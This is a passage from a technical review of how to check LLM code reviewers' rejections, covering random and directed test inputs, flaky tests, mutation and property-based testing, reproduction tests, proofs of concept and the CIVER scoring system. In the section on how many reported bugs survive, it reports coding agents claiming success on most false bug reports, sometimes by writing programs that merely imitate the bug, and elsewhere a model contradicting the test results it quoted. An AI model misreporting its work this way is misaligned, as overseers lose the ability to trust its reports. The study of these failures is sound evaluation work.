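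Most of these comparisons were inconclusive, and the filter kept the NO verdict. But it reversed four NO verdicts for a function that computes shortest path lengths. In two of them, the original code and the fix behaved the same on the malformed data, which the filter counted as evidence that the fix was unnecessary. In the other two, the fix failed on the malformed data. A fifth reversal, for a related function, was based on empty graphs.

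In all five cases the program under review was labeled "correct", so these reversals counted as successes for the filter. The successes were luck, because none of the runs tested the graph behavior in question. The same inputs could just as easily have reversed a correct NO.

EvalPlus deals with invalid inputs by adding *contracts*, which are conditions an input must meet before the function runs. A contract for a function on positive integers might be `assert n > 0`. Liu and colleagues wrote contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 HumanEval tasks. Contracts would have caught the malformed graphs, but not the empty ones if the requirement allows empty graphs.

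### How many random inputs are enough

Suppose that the original program and the fix differ on a fraction *p* of valid inputs, and that we choose *n* inputs at random, independently of one another. Each input misses the difference with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

Let *p* be the chance that a random input shows a difference between the code and its proposed fix. If *p* is 1%, the chance of seeing no difference is about 82% with 20 inputs (0.99^20) and about 5% with 300 inputs (0.99^300). As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of seeing a difference takes about 3/*p* inputs.

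| Where the programs differ | *p* | 20 inputs all miss | 300 inputs all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input in ten | 10% | 12% | almost never |
| One input in a hundred | 1% | 82% | 5% |
| Century years that aren't leap years | 0.75% | 86% | 10% |
| A single 32-bit integer | 0.00000002% | almost always | almost always |

The third row is the leap-year function that checks only whether a year is divisible by 4. It is wrong for three years in every 400. In the fourth row, a 95% chance of exposing the bug would take about 13 billion inputs. Such bugs occur in real code. For example, Java's absolute value function returns a negative number for the smallest 32-bit integer, −2,147,483,648, because the positive value is one too large for the type. Of the 39 faulty programs that Farrag found by following up rejections under the explain-and-fix prompt, 22 failed only at some numeric limit.

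No realistic number of random inputs will find such a bug, but a tester who deliberately tries the smallest and largest integers will find it at once. Inputs chosen this way are called *directed*. Typical choices are zero, one, minus one, an empty list, a list with repeated items, and values on either side of every number in the requirement. The leap-year rule uses 4, 100 and 400, so a tester would try multiples of each. For `before`, a tester could try every list of up to three numbers chosen from 0 to 3, with each of those numbers as `x`. That takes only 340 calls, many of which have `x` as the first item in the list.

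The value of *p* also depends on how the inputs are chosen. If a generator produces only familiar years, such as 1901 to 2099, it will never find a year on which the two leap-year functions differ, because 2000 is the only century year in that range and both functions handle it correctly. For that generator *p* is zero, so running more inputs doesn't help. Test inputs written by models may well be limited in a similar way. Jin and Chen recognize the risk of relying on GPT-4o for all the inputs and suggest using several generators.

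### Failures that come from the environment

A test can fail even when the program and the expected value are both correct. Time limits are a common cause, because no limit can always distinguish an endless loop from a slow computation. The filter's original code made this worse by counting the time needed to start a new process toward the program's limit. It could also check for a result before it had arrived. Many correct programs failed their own tests on Farrag's Windows machine when it was under load, so Farrag reran the filter with a wrapper that timed only the execution.

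When a program timed out in the audit, Farrag counted the timeout as a failure if the program was labeled buggy and set the program aside if it was labeled correct. This is a reasonable way to clean a benchmark, but a team reviewing new code has no labels and must decide what a timeout means without them.

Some tests are *flaky*: they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, for instance because they depend on timing or random numbers. Wang and colleagues ran each generated test 20 times with each patch and kept it only if it passed all 20 times with one patch and failed at least once with the other. This removes most tests that often fail at random, but the rule is fairly lenient. A test that failed at random one time in 20 regardless of the patch would meet it about 46% of the time. Requiring the test to fail all 20 times with the second patch would be safer, but would also discard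 tests for intermittent bugs.

A hardware testbench can also fail a module that has no logical fault. Mahmud removed six such Verilog modules, all labeled buggy, from the benchmark. Three contained an explicit delay, which made their outputs change too late for a testbench that checked them every few picoseconds. The other three differed from the reference only at the start of the simulation, before the first clock edge or before any input had changed. One of them differed in 2 of 100 samples, and all twelve models judged it correct.

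The twelve models gave 72 verdicts on those six modules. Of these, 59 were YES, and they made up exactly half of the missed bugs in the uncleaned set of 120 pairs. Before the cleanup, most models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one code generator. All of those apparent misses came from the three modules with delays. Nine of the twelve models missed none of that generator's other bugs.

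Zhu and Ranawat (2026), in *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?*, compared simulation with formal equivalence checking as ways to score repaired hardware designs. In one group of results, the two methods led to opposite conclusions about whether showing the model the specification helps. Nearly all of the disagreement came from how each method treated the reset signal and the first clock cycle, so even a formal proof of equivalence depends on a convention about where to start comparing.

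### Stronger oracles and what they assure

Jin and Chen suggest strengthening the filter with property-based and metamorphic tests, which don't need a separate expected value for each input. In *property-based testing*, the tester states a rule that every output must satisfy, and a program generates many inputs and checks the rule on each. For example, any 400 consecutive years must contain exactly 97 leap years. The function that checks only for divisibility by 4 gives 100, so it fails for every starting year.

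Sometimes a property determines the answer completely. In the factorial task, for any input *k* above 1, a result *m* is right if *m*! is divisible by *k* and (*m* − 1)! isn't. Checking this takes two divisions and would have exposed both the wrong example and the wrong reference program. Passing such a check proves that the output is right for that input, but not for inputs the generator never produced.

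A *metamorphic test* checks a known relation between outputs, like the one that exposed the bug in `before` in the first section. Swapping the arguments of `gcd` shouldn't change the result, and neither should adding 400 to the year in `is_leap`. A program that satisfies the relation may still have a bug. The faulty leap-year function gives the same answer for *y* and *y* + 400 because 400 is divisible by 4, so this relation can't expose its bug.

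*Mutation testing* evaluates the tests, not the program under review. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change such as `<=` in place of `<`, and counts how many of these *mutants* fail at least one test. If the tests for `is_leap` cover only 2023, 2024 and 2000, a mutant that replaces `y % 400 == 0` with `y % 400 >= 0` passes all three, because the new condition is always true. The mutant wrongly returns `True` for 1900, so adding a test that expects `False` for that year supplies the missing case.

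Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on how useful this is. They cut their large HumanEval test suites down in several ways and measured how many of GPT-4's solutions still passed. A lower pass rate means the smaller suite caught more of the wrong solutions.

| Tests kept for each HumanEval task | Average number of tests | GPT-4 solutions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests only | 9.6 | 88.4% |
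| Original tests, plus enough to keep branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Original tests, plus enough to catch the same mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Original tests, plus enough to catch other models' wrong solutions | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All tests | 764.1 | 76.2% |

Tests chosen by the mutants they caught found more errors than almost the same number of tests chosen by coverage. Choosing tests by the real mistakes of other models worked better still. This fits Mahmud's finding that reviewers miss real bugs more often than synthetic ones, and it suggests that a high mutation score mainly shows that the tests catch simple mistakes.

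A formal proof can cover inputs that nobody runs. A *bounded* proof, for example, covers every input up to a fixed size or number of steps. *GRODE-RTL* (2026), a study of hardware repair, compared each repaired design with its reference over 20 clock cycles, starting with all stored values at zero. A solver searched for an input sequence that would make the two designs differ. If it found none, the designs agree on every sequence within those 20 cycles. A single 8-bit input has 2^160 possible sequences over 20 cycles, too many to simulate.

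The guarantee holds only for the cycles checked, so if a repair broke a counter that wraps around after 32 cycles, a 20-cycle check could miss it. The check also can't detect a fault that needs a nonzero starting value and can't arise from zero within the 20 cycles.

A full proof has no such bound and covers every input the specification allows, but it can take a lot of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

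If a model writes a proof that a program can check step by step, nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. People still have to read what the proof states. A proof that a function never causes a memory error rules out a dangerous class of faults, but the function can still return the wrong answer. To prove a YES verdict, someone would have to translate the whole written requirement into a formal specification.

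## Checking a rejection by reproducing the defect

The fix-guided filter checks a NO indirectly, by comparing the program with the reviewer's fix. A more direct way is to turn the complaint into a test and see whether the submitted program fails it for the reason the reviewer gave.

### From a complaint to a test

The function `before` from the first section should return the element just before the first `x` in a list, or `None` if there isn't one. Suppose a reviewer rejects it because it returns the last element when `x` comes first. Checking that complaint takes five steps:

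1. Write down an input and the result the reviewer expects. Here, `before([3, 5, 8], 3)` should return `None`.
2. Run the submitted program on that input. It returns 8, so the test fails.
3. Make sure that this is the failure in the complaint. A misspelled name or a missing package would also make the test fail, but with a different error.
4. Check that the expected result follows from the requirement. It does, because nothing comes before the 3.
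5. Run the same test on repaired code. If it passes, the repair has removed the failure.

If the program returns the expected result in step 2, the complaint is wrong about that input.

Running code can't do step 4. If a reviewer wrongly believes that 2000 wasn't a leap year, a correct `is_leap` function fails the reviewer's test and a fix with the same mistake passes, so running them never reveals that the NO is wrong. But the dispute is now about whether 2000 was a leap year, which is much easier to check than whether the whole function is right.

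As this example shows, step 5 is weak evidence when the reviewer also wrote the repair. It mainly catches tests that fail whatever the program does.

### Tests that fail before a fix and pass after it

A test that fails on the code before a change and passes after it is a *fail-to-pass test*. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in eight programming languages, defines it formally. If *R* is the original code and *R* ∘ *X* is the code after patch *X*, a test *t* reproduces the problem when

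exec(*t*, *R*) = fail and exec(*t*, *R* ∘ *X*) = pass.

When a model submits several tests, at least one must fail on the original code and all of them must pass on the patched code. Without the second requirement, a model could submit many failing tests and get credit if only one was right.

*Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) explains that benchmarks of this kind give the model the issue description and the old code, then apply the developers' fix to score the model's tests. A team reviewing new code can run the test on the submitted code, but it doesn't have a developers' fix, so for step 5 it often has only the reviewer's own repair.

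Writing such tests for large projects is hard, mostly for mundane reasons. Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, ran two open-source tools with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, on real issues from Python projects. Of the 994 tests the tools produced, 435 failed to reproduce the issue. The test environment was broken in 120 of these failures. Another 101 tests misused a library, 65 followed steps that would never trigger the bug, and 58 checked the wrong thing, while only 19 failures came from a misread requirement.

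Without step 3, many of these tests would look like confirmations. In one issue, a Django command for loading data crashed when a table's name was an SQL keyword. The generated test also crashed, but only because it had never created the table.

One of the tools, AssertFlip, avoids this by having the model write a test that passes on the buggy code and then reversing the assertion. For `before`, it would start with a test that expects 8, check that it passes, and then change the expected result to `None`. The passing run shows that the setup works. With GPT-5 mini, 17.1% of AssertFlip's tests failed to reproduce their issue, compared with 39.2% for OpenHands, a general coding agent. But AssertFlip produced far fewer tests, and on the benchmark's leaderboard it reproduced only 45.5% of the issues, compared with 62.4% for OpenHands. The models used are small and now old, so current models should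 do better.

### Reviewing patches with and without the official tests

The most detailed study of this kind of evidence is by Guo and colleagues. They collected 411 attempts by three agents, based on GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5, to resolve issues in open-source projects, and labeled each attempt by running the project's official tests. The main set has 154 attempts by GPT-5.4, of which 101 failed. In 76 of those, the patch left out something the issue required, which is hard to spot because a patch shows only what changed.

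Guo and colleagues call a disputed requirement *groundable* if the reviewer has an independent check that can settle whether the patch meets it. They argue that groundability affects review quality more consistently than the size of the reviewing model does.

The Django patch from the first section shows why. Its guard lets the integer 1 through because `1 == True` in Python. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, accepted the patch in all five votes when it received only the issue and the patch. When it also received the result of the official test, it rejected the patch in all five. The agent's patch included a test that used the value 1 and would have failed, but the agent never got the test to run and submitted the patch anyway.

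Llama also rejected the patch when given automatically compiled notes that nobody had checked, one of which warned that the guard might behave surprisingly for 0 and 1. But with notes like these, it rejected about three quarters of the correct patches too.

Guo and colleagues compared six reviewers on 122 attempts that they had set aside for testing:

| Reviewer | Faulty patches rejected, unchecked notes | Correct patches rejected, unchecked notes | Faulty patches rejected, official results | Correct patches rejected, official results |
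|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the labels came from the same official tests. The reviewer only had to read "passed" or "failed" and answer accordingly, which a one-line script could do. Surprisingly, Qwen 2.5 72B couldn't do this reliably. Guo and colleagues examined 198 of its votes against correct patches and found that in 173 the model contradicted the evidence it cited, typically by claiming that the tests had failed while quoting a line that said they had passed. They sensibly recommend that a program, not a model, should act on a decisive test result.

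New work has no official tests, so they also built a version that a team could really use. It goes through these stages until one gives an answer:

- If the patch changes no code, reject it.
- If the patch causes an error that static analysis can detect without running the code, reject it.
- Have Gemini 2.5 Pro write a test from the issue and the patch. Keep the test only if it fails on the unpatched code because the requested behavior is missing. Then run it on the patched code, and reject the patch if the test still fails or accept it if the test passes.
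- Otherwise, ask Llama 3.1 8B to vote five times, with "uncertain" as an option.

The results were much weaker. On 121 GPT-5.4 attempts, this procedure rejected 76% of the faulty patches (the study's "catch") but also 66% of the correct ones ("over-rejection"). On 59 Gemini attempts, it rejected 80% of the faulty patches and 67% of the correct ones.

Llama made 19 of the 21 false rejections, so the generated tests were not to blame for most of them. The stages before Llama settled only 36 of the 121 attempts. The 66% therefore mainly reflects how seldom the procedure produced a usable check.

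But the tests weren't very informative either. When a generated test still failed on the patched code, the patch was faulty 82% of the time. When the test passed, the patch was correct only 30% of the time. Guo and colleagues treat the failures as strong evidence and the passes as weak evidence, but about 70% of the attempts that changed any code were faulty to begin with. A failure therefore made a fault only somewhat more likely, and a pass barely changed the odds. These percentages are rough because they rest on at most 22 decisions.

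A passing test can refute one complaint about a patch, but it is weak evidence for accepting the patch because it covers only part of the required behavior. For another Django issue, the generated test failed on the old code and passed on the agent's patch, but the patch still failed the official tests because the issue required more than the generated test checked.

Generated tests can also require too much. In one case, a test failed on both the agent's patch and the developers' fix, so it was checking for something the issue hadn't asked for. Running the test on the developers' fix exposed the mistake, but a team with only the new patch would have to find it by reading the issue.

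Errors unrelated to the patch caused trouble too. During development, one such error led the reviewer to reject four of five correct patches.

### Crash detectors and proofs of concept

Security flaws are often easier to confirm, because many cause a program to do something no requirement would allow. A *sanitizer* makes such behavior visible. AddressSanitizer, for example, adds checks to a C or C++ program that stop the program and print a report when it reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved. Without those checks, a write one byte past the end of a buffer may have no visible effect.

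A *proof of concept* is an input, script or series of commands that triggers a suspected flaw. It can be harmless if it runs against a private copy of the software and has an effect that is easy to see but does no damage. To show that an attacker could run commands on a server, for instance, a proof of concept only needs to create an empty file there.

*From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026), which audits proofs of concept from research on LLMs and security, gives an example from the web framework Beego. Beego had a flaw that let an attacker insert a script into a page. The proof of concept sends a script to the server. The faulty version, 2.3.5, returns the script unchanged, so a browser would run it, while the repaired version, 2.3.6, returns it as plain text.

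Chen ran all 102 cases in one benchmark. In 30 of them, the proof of concept produced a sign of success and the result could be usefully compared with a patched version. Twenty of those 30 failed the comparison because the same sign appeared on the patched version. One supposed reproduction of an OpenSSL flaw passed a null pointer directly to a function, which crashes any version of OpenSSL. Its code includes the comment "simulate vulnerability". Chen also ran 19 of the proofs of concept on harmless input, and 7 still reported success. Only two cases passed every control.

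The 20 probably overstates the problem a little, because some of the "patched" versions came from old package archives that never received the fix, so the attack should still have worked on them. The result also comes from only one benchmark. But it strongly supports step 5, because without the run on repaired code, all 30 would have looked like successes.

A script can also miss a successful attack. For Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library, the attack worked, but the script reported that nothing had happened because it checked for a marker file that the attack never created.

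### A compulsory reproduction step

Agarwal made reproduction compulsory after the false alarm about OpenSSL. One agent first argues that a suspected flaw is real, while two others see only the claim and try to refute it from the code. If the suspected flaw survives, five agents repeat this process, some with the full background and some with only the claim. The next step is to try to reproduce the flaw by running the code, on a rented cloud machine if necessary. Finally, a model from a different company reviews what is left. A suspected flaw with a strong argument but no successful run can still reach this last review, marked as unconfirmed.

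Agarwal estimates that the opening round removed 63% of the roughly 171 candidates and the round with five agents removed 42% of the rest. That would leave about 37 for the compulsory run, and about 36 survived to the end. Reading the code therefore accounted for nearly all the rejections, although Agarwal worked out these percentages afterward and they are only approximate. The finished procedure discarded 25 of 30 candidates in the two campaigns that used it.

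The compulsory run also produced a false confirmation. A proof of concept for the wolfSSL encryption library was supposed to detect a leak involving a nonce, a number meant to be used only once, but it detected a nonce that its own code had computed. Agarwal then added a rule that a proof of concept must measure its target's behavior, not its own by-products. Running this proof of concept against a repaired library should also have revealed the mistake, because it would still have detected its own nonce.

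### How many reported bugs survive

Figures from large campaigns vary enormously, mainly because they start counting at different points.

In *AnyPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models search for bugs in 12 large projects, including Firefox, OpenSSL and SQLite. The models wrote about 2,700 reports. After automated reproduction and a final check by three of the researchers, 121 new bugs remained, or about 4.5% of the reports. Developers have confirmed 108 of these bugs and fixed 92. Some of the other reports were duplicates, so they weren't all false.

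Zhao and colleagues also tested whether ordinary coding agents can reliably reproduce bugs. They gave each agent 96 real and 96 false bug reports and told it to write a proof of concept for each or report that it couldn't. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, reported success on 92 of the 96 false reports, and Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, reported success on 82. Sometimes an agent wrote a separate program that imitated the bug without running any of the project's code. Of the 186 proofs of concept that Claude Code produced, only 43 were valid.

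The paper's own system splits the work between several agents. One checks the facts in the report, and another writes and runs a proof of concept. A third, which doesn't see the second one's reasoning, writes down what the bug should look like when it occurs, reruns the proof of concept in a clean environment and bases its verdict only on what it observes there. With this system, the same two models rejected 82 and 92 of the 96 false reports.

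At the other extreme, Anthropic (2026) reports that by November 2, 2026, outside security firms had tried to reproduce 6,376 of the flaws that its Claude models found in open-source software and had confirmed 6,009 of them (94.2%).

That rate covers only the candidates the firms had reviewed, about 17% of the 37,966 the models had produced, and Anthropic gives priority to the flaws that seem most serious. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed findings also include duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

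The models' severity ratings were less accurate. In an update from May, Anthropic reported on 1,752 findings that its model had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% of them as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical.

Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure than the firms' judgments. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them by November, though patches take time and many of the reports were recent. Human review also takes time, and VulnCheck, a security company, calculated that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer after five months.

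The difference between 4.5% and 94.2% in the share of real bugs can't be attributed to reproduction alone, because Anthropic used stronger models and its percentage covers only findings already selected for review.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that earlier attempts to have models read the code produced too many false positives to be practical. In the current system, the model writes and runs test cases, so it can discard suspected bugs that it can't reproduce. The report gives no rates for either approach. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, Mozilla fixed 271 bugs found this way in Firefox 150. The models also got better between the two attempts, so the test cases don't explain all of the improvement.

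Some organizations now ask outsiders for this evidence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of LLMs in vulnerability research, lists two bug bounty programs that require proof with every report, but found no measurement of the requirement's effect.

### Complaints that resist reproduction

Failing to reproduce a bug doesn't show that it isn't there. The reports that Zhao and colleagues collected included 48 confirmed bugs that people had found. Their system produced a valid proof of concept for only 24 of them with Claude and 26 with Codex. *Ulysses* (2026) estimates from a sample of published security advisories that roughly half lacked proof that the flaw was exploitable.

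How much a failed attempt to reproduce a bug should count against the report depends on where the report came from. With Codex, the system rejected 21 of the 48 real bugs reported by people and 47 of the 48 false reports. If half of all incoming reports are real, about 31% of the rejected ones are real. If only one in 20 is real, about 2% of the rejected ones are, mostly because so few reports were real to begin with.

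Some reported defects are especially hard to reproduce. A *race condition*, for example, is a bug that appears only when two parts of a program run in an unlucky order. If that happens once in 10,000 runs, a test that runs 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of missing it. The same problem affects step 5, because a test that passes after the repair might have passed without it.

Performance complaints are hard to check because requirements seldom specify how fast a program must be, and timings vary between machines. A large difference within a single run can still be convincing. Zhao and colleagues' system found that Firefox's JavaScript engine took 165 milliseconds to negate the text "2147483648" 200,000 times, but only 5 milliseconds to do the same with "42". Both results were correct, so no ordinary test would have failed. A slowdown of a few percent would be much harder to distinguish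 from noise.

Missing features cause a problem in step 3. If a reviewer complains that a module lacks a function called `after`, a test that calls `after` will stop with an error saying that the name doesn't exist. A misspelled name in the test gives the same error, so only the requirement can show whether the function should be there. If the requirement doesn't name the function, the tester has to invent a name, and a correct program that uses a different one will fail the test.

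When the requirement is unclear, running a program can show what it does but not whether that behavior is a defect. Developers told Zhao and colleagues that two of the reported behaviors were intentional, and then revised the documentation. Agarwal faced a harder version of this problem when looking for defects in the C++ standard, because its text can't be executed. One approach was to run 587 small programs through several compilers, look for disagreements, and then read the standard to decide whether a compiler or the text was wrong.

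A claim that a program might fail under some rare condition remains undecided until someone produces that condition. The overflow in Little CMS was undecided until an agent searched for a smaller input that would trigger it.

If a complaint is left undecided, a person may have to spend time looking at it. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied 433 warnings from a tool that the Chinese technology company Tencent uses to check code without running it. Developers spent 10 to 20 minutes on each warning, and 328 of the 433 were false.

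## Giving the reviewer run results or repaired code and letting it decide

Anyone can check a reproduced defect by running the code again. It takes less work to leave the verdict to a model but give it more evidence, either results from running the program or an edited version to compare with the original.

### Showing the reviewer what the program returned

In one part of the replication, Farrag added run results to the explain-and-fix prompt. For each example in the requirement, the prompt now included the value the program had returned, the expected value and whether they matched. The six reviewers then judged the same 1,036 programs again.

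| Reviewer | False rejection, explain-and-fix prompt | False rejection, with run results added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.4% | 27.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 18.4% | 16.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| All six | 16.0% | 14.4% |

On audited labels, the run results changed the false-rejection rate by −1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to −0.4), well short of Farrag's five-point threshold. The rate was still higher than the 10.6% from the verdict-only prompt, which included no run results. On adjudicated labels, the change was −0.4 points, and the interval (−1.4 to 0.5) includes zero.

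More individual verdicts changed than the totals show. On correct programs, 96 rejections became acceptances and 57 acceptances became rejections. Some of these changes are probably noise. At the one-in-six rate found earlier for repeated requests, asking again would have reversed about 68 of the original 406 rejections.

The stronger models didn't benefit from the run results. Qwen 3.7 Plus showed no change, and the rate at which Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly rejected programs rose by 2.4 points. Part of that rise may come from the setup, because some of its answers with run results came through different client software. For programs where the client stayed the same, the rise was 1.3 points, which could be chance.

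The run results helped more with buggy programs. With the explain-and-fix prompt alone, the six reviewers had accepted only 29 buggy programs between them. With the run results, 22 of those acceptances became rejections, while 5 correct rejections became acceptances. One would expect this if some of the missed bugs made an example fail.

Even this simple evidence was hard to prepare. In a pilot, a wrong function name caused the block to list every HumanEval program as having failed to load. In the main run, the block was wrong or incomplete for 389 of the 1,036 programs, and Farrag had to correct it and ask the reviewers again. The requirements for eighteen tasks contained no usable example.

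### How much a passing example should count

Farrag cites a similar result from *How Reliable Is LLM-as-Judge for Patch Correctness Assessment?* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which telling two LLM judges that all tests had passed did not significantly affect their judgments.

When code passes easy cases, a reviewer should often change its verdict very little. Suppose a reviewer rejects a leap-year function that checks only for divisibility by 4, because it returns `True` for 1900. The function passes the examples, which cover 2023, 2024 and 2000, but it would pass them whether or not the complaint about 1900 was right, so the results have no bearing on that complaint.

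The value of a pass depends on how many buggy programs would also pass. Suppose that 35 of 100 rejected programs are correct and that all 35 pass the examples. If 90% of the 65 buggy programs also pass, a pass raises the chance that a program is correct from 35% to only 37%. If 10% of them pass, the chance rises to 84%. The first case is closer to what happens when the programmer or a coding agent has already run the examples, because the remaining bugs are mostly ones the examples miss.

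Farrag's benchmark was closer to the second case. For 55 of the MBPP tasks, the examples were the same three assertions that had determined the labels, so a reviewer that followed the results would have made no errors on those tasks. The reviewers evidently didn't do this, because leaving those tasks out barely changed the overall effect (−1.4 points instead of −1.5). Official test results had a much larger effect on the weak reviewers that Guo and colleagues tested, but official tests cover far more of the requirement than a few printed examples.

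### An agent that ran only its own fix

A reviewer that can run code could choose a more useful input than the printed examples. Codex could do this when it reviewed 143 correct and 157 buggy HumanEval programs for Farrag, but it almost always ran only its own fix.

Codex issued commands in 171 reviews, all of which ended in NO. It accepted 117 programs without running any of them. It therefore seems to have reached its verdicts by reading the code, and to have used Python mainly to check its repairs.

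Codex caught all 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18.2%). The six reviewers without tools rejected an average of 8.8% of correct programs on HumanEval, and GPT-6 Luna, from the same company as Codex, rejected 16.8%. Codex ran a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the comparison doesn't show whether access to Python helped or hurt.

Running the fix doesn't test the complaint, because the complaint is about the submitted program. Take the correct `is_leap` function and the needless rewrite that a reviewer might propose. An agent that runs the rewrite on 1900 gets `False`, as it should, and may conclude that it has repaired a bug. The submitted function also returns `False` for 1900, but the agent never finds out. To learn whether the complaint is right about an input, it has to run the submitted program on that input:

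| Submitted program | Fix | What follows for this input |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | Right result | The complaint is right, and the fix works |
| Right result | Right result | The complaint is wrong, and the fix was unnecessary |
| Wrong result | Wrong result | The complaint is right, but the fix doesn't work |
| Right result | Wrong result | The complaint is wrong, and the fix does damage |

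An agent that runs only the fix can't distinguish the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth.

Needless fixes are common when models edit code without testing it. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Mahon (2026) had several models repeatedly try to fix programs. The models consistently claimed to find bugs in bug-free programs, and they damaged correct programs at a higher rate than they repaired buggy ones. They often ended up in an endless cycle of adding and removing the same changes.

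A simple remedy would be to tell the agent to run the submitted program, unchanged, on the input in its complaint before it writes a fix, and then to run the fix on the same input. An agent may ignore that instruction, so building the step into the *harness*, the software that controls the agent, is safer. The harness can keep the submitted program in a file that the agent can't change, require an input and an expected result with every NO, and run both programs itself. Someone still has to check the expected result against the requirement. Farrag didn't test either remedy.

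A harness also needs a rule for disagreements between the model and the run. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives one for agents that revise their own prompts. Let *M*(*p*) be 1 if a proposed change *p* passes a set of mechanical checks, and let *T*(*p*) be 1 if a judge model approves it. The system applies the change only if

*M*(*p*) ∧ *T*(*p*) = 1,

which means that both must be 1. It then keeps the change only if the measured pass rate is at least as high as before. Under this rule, the model can't approve a change that fails a check, but it can still block a good one. The rule therefore guards against false acceptances and does nothing about false rejections. Code review would also need a rule for the opposite case, in which a run that contradicts a specific complaint removes it, whatever the model thinks.

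### Scoring a complaint against edited code

Song and colleagues' system, CIVER, uses edited code instead of run results. It turns the control described earlier into two conditions on a model's score.

Let *p*(program, *c*) be the probability that complaint *c* is true of a program. If *c* is valid, two conditions should hold:

*p*(program after a targeted repair, *c*) < *p*(original program, *c*)

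*p*(program after an unrelated edit, *c*) = *p*(original program, *c*)

For `before`, the complaint might be that the function returns the last element of the list when `x` comes first. A targeted repair returns `None` in that case, so the complaint is no longer true. An unrelated edit might make the function raise an error when `x` is missing, which changes its behavior but leaves the complaint true. CIVER also uses edits that preserve the program's behavior, such as renaming `s` to `items`, and these shouldn't change the score either.

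The unrelated edit is a control, because without it a model could satisfy the first condition by lowering its score after any edit. LLM judges do react to changes that shouldn't matter. Moon, Hwang and colleagues found in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover* that variable names, comments and formatting biased judgments of code that does the same thing. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) tested 26 models as judges of code, and all were sensitive to such changes.

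CIVER has three trainable parts, which work in this order:

1. An LLM reviews the code and writes complaints. The *review module* turns each one into a structured claim with a location and supporting code, and scores how well it fits the program.
2. An LLM writes several candidate edits, including targeted repairs, unrelated edits and edits that preserve behavior. The *intervention module* ranks them and selects the one most likely to address the complaint.
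3. The review module scores the complaint again for each edited version. The *verifier module* combines the original score with the changes and gives a final probability that the complaint is valid.

Training changes only the three modules, not the LLMs. The modules have about 9 million parameters in total, very few compared with an LLM. Their training examples include defective programs paired with repaired versions from SWE-Review-Bench, a benchmark of *pull requests* (proposed changes to a project's code).

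Two of the seven penalties used in training correspond to the two conditions. If *s* is the review module's score and *m* is the drop that a repair should cause, they are

max(0, *m* + *s*(repaired) − *s*(original))

|*s*(unrelated edit) − *s*(original)|.

When *m* is 1, a repair that lowers the score from 2 to 0.5 gets no penalty, while one that lowers it only to 1.8 gets a penalty of 0.8. An unrelated edit that lowers the score from 2 to 1.8 gets a penalty of 0.2.

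### How well the scores separate real defects from false ones

Song and colleagues report that CIVER told defective programs from their repaired versions with 77% accuracy in matched pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Their detailed tables show 84% to 89% for the same benchmark, and they don't explain the difference.

They also report an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.760 on projects that CIVER hadn't seen in training. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The 0.760 appears to be for the algebra library SymPy, the best of three projects, ahead of Django (0.73) and the machine-learning library scikit-learn (0.67). In this test, the positive cases were drops in score after a repair, compared with no drop at all.

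Matched pairs make the task easier than real review because one program in each pair is certain to have the defect, whereas a team with a single program has to decide whether the complaint is true at all. On AACR-Bench, which tests this directly, CIVER's AUROC was only 0.60, compared with 0.57 for the LLM reviewer alone. CIVER was still useful, reducing false complaints from an average of 2.14 to 1.65 per pull request while losing almost none of the valid ones.

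It isn't clear how much of CIVER's performance comes from comparing edits. The penalty for reacting to unrelated edits matters within this design, since accuracy on matched pairs fell from 84% to 71% when Song and colleagues removed it. But in another comparison, CIVER ranked 88% of the pairs correctly, and a small neural network trained only to predict whether a complaint was valid ranked 85% correctly.

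One weakness of CIVER is that it often picks the wrong edit. In a test with one relevant edit among five candidates, it picked the right one 43% of the time, and with 17 candidates, 17% of the time. If the edit doesn't address the complaint, an unchanged score is no evidence against the complaint.

After training on Python, CIVER raised the AUROC for PHP from 0.59 to 0.75 but lowered it for C# from 0.79 to 0.56.

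AACR-Bench also includes a comparison with a "fix-guided" method, which had an AUROC of 0.57. That method was a prompt inspired by Jin and Chen's filter, not the filter itself, so the comparison doesn't show whether CIVER does better or worse than running the code.

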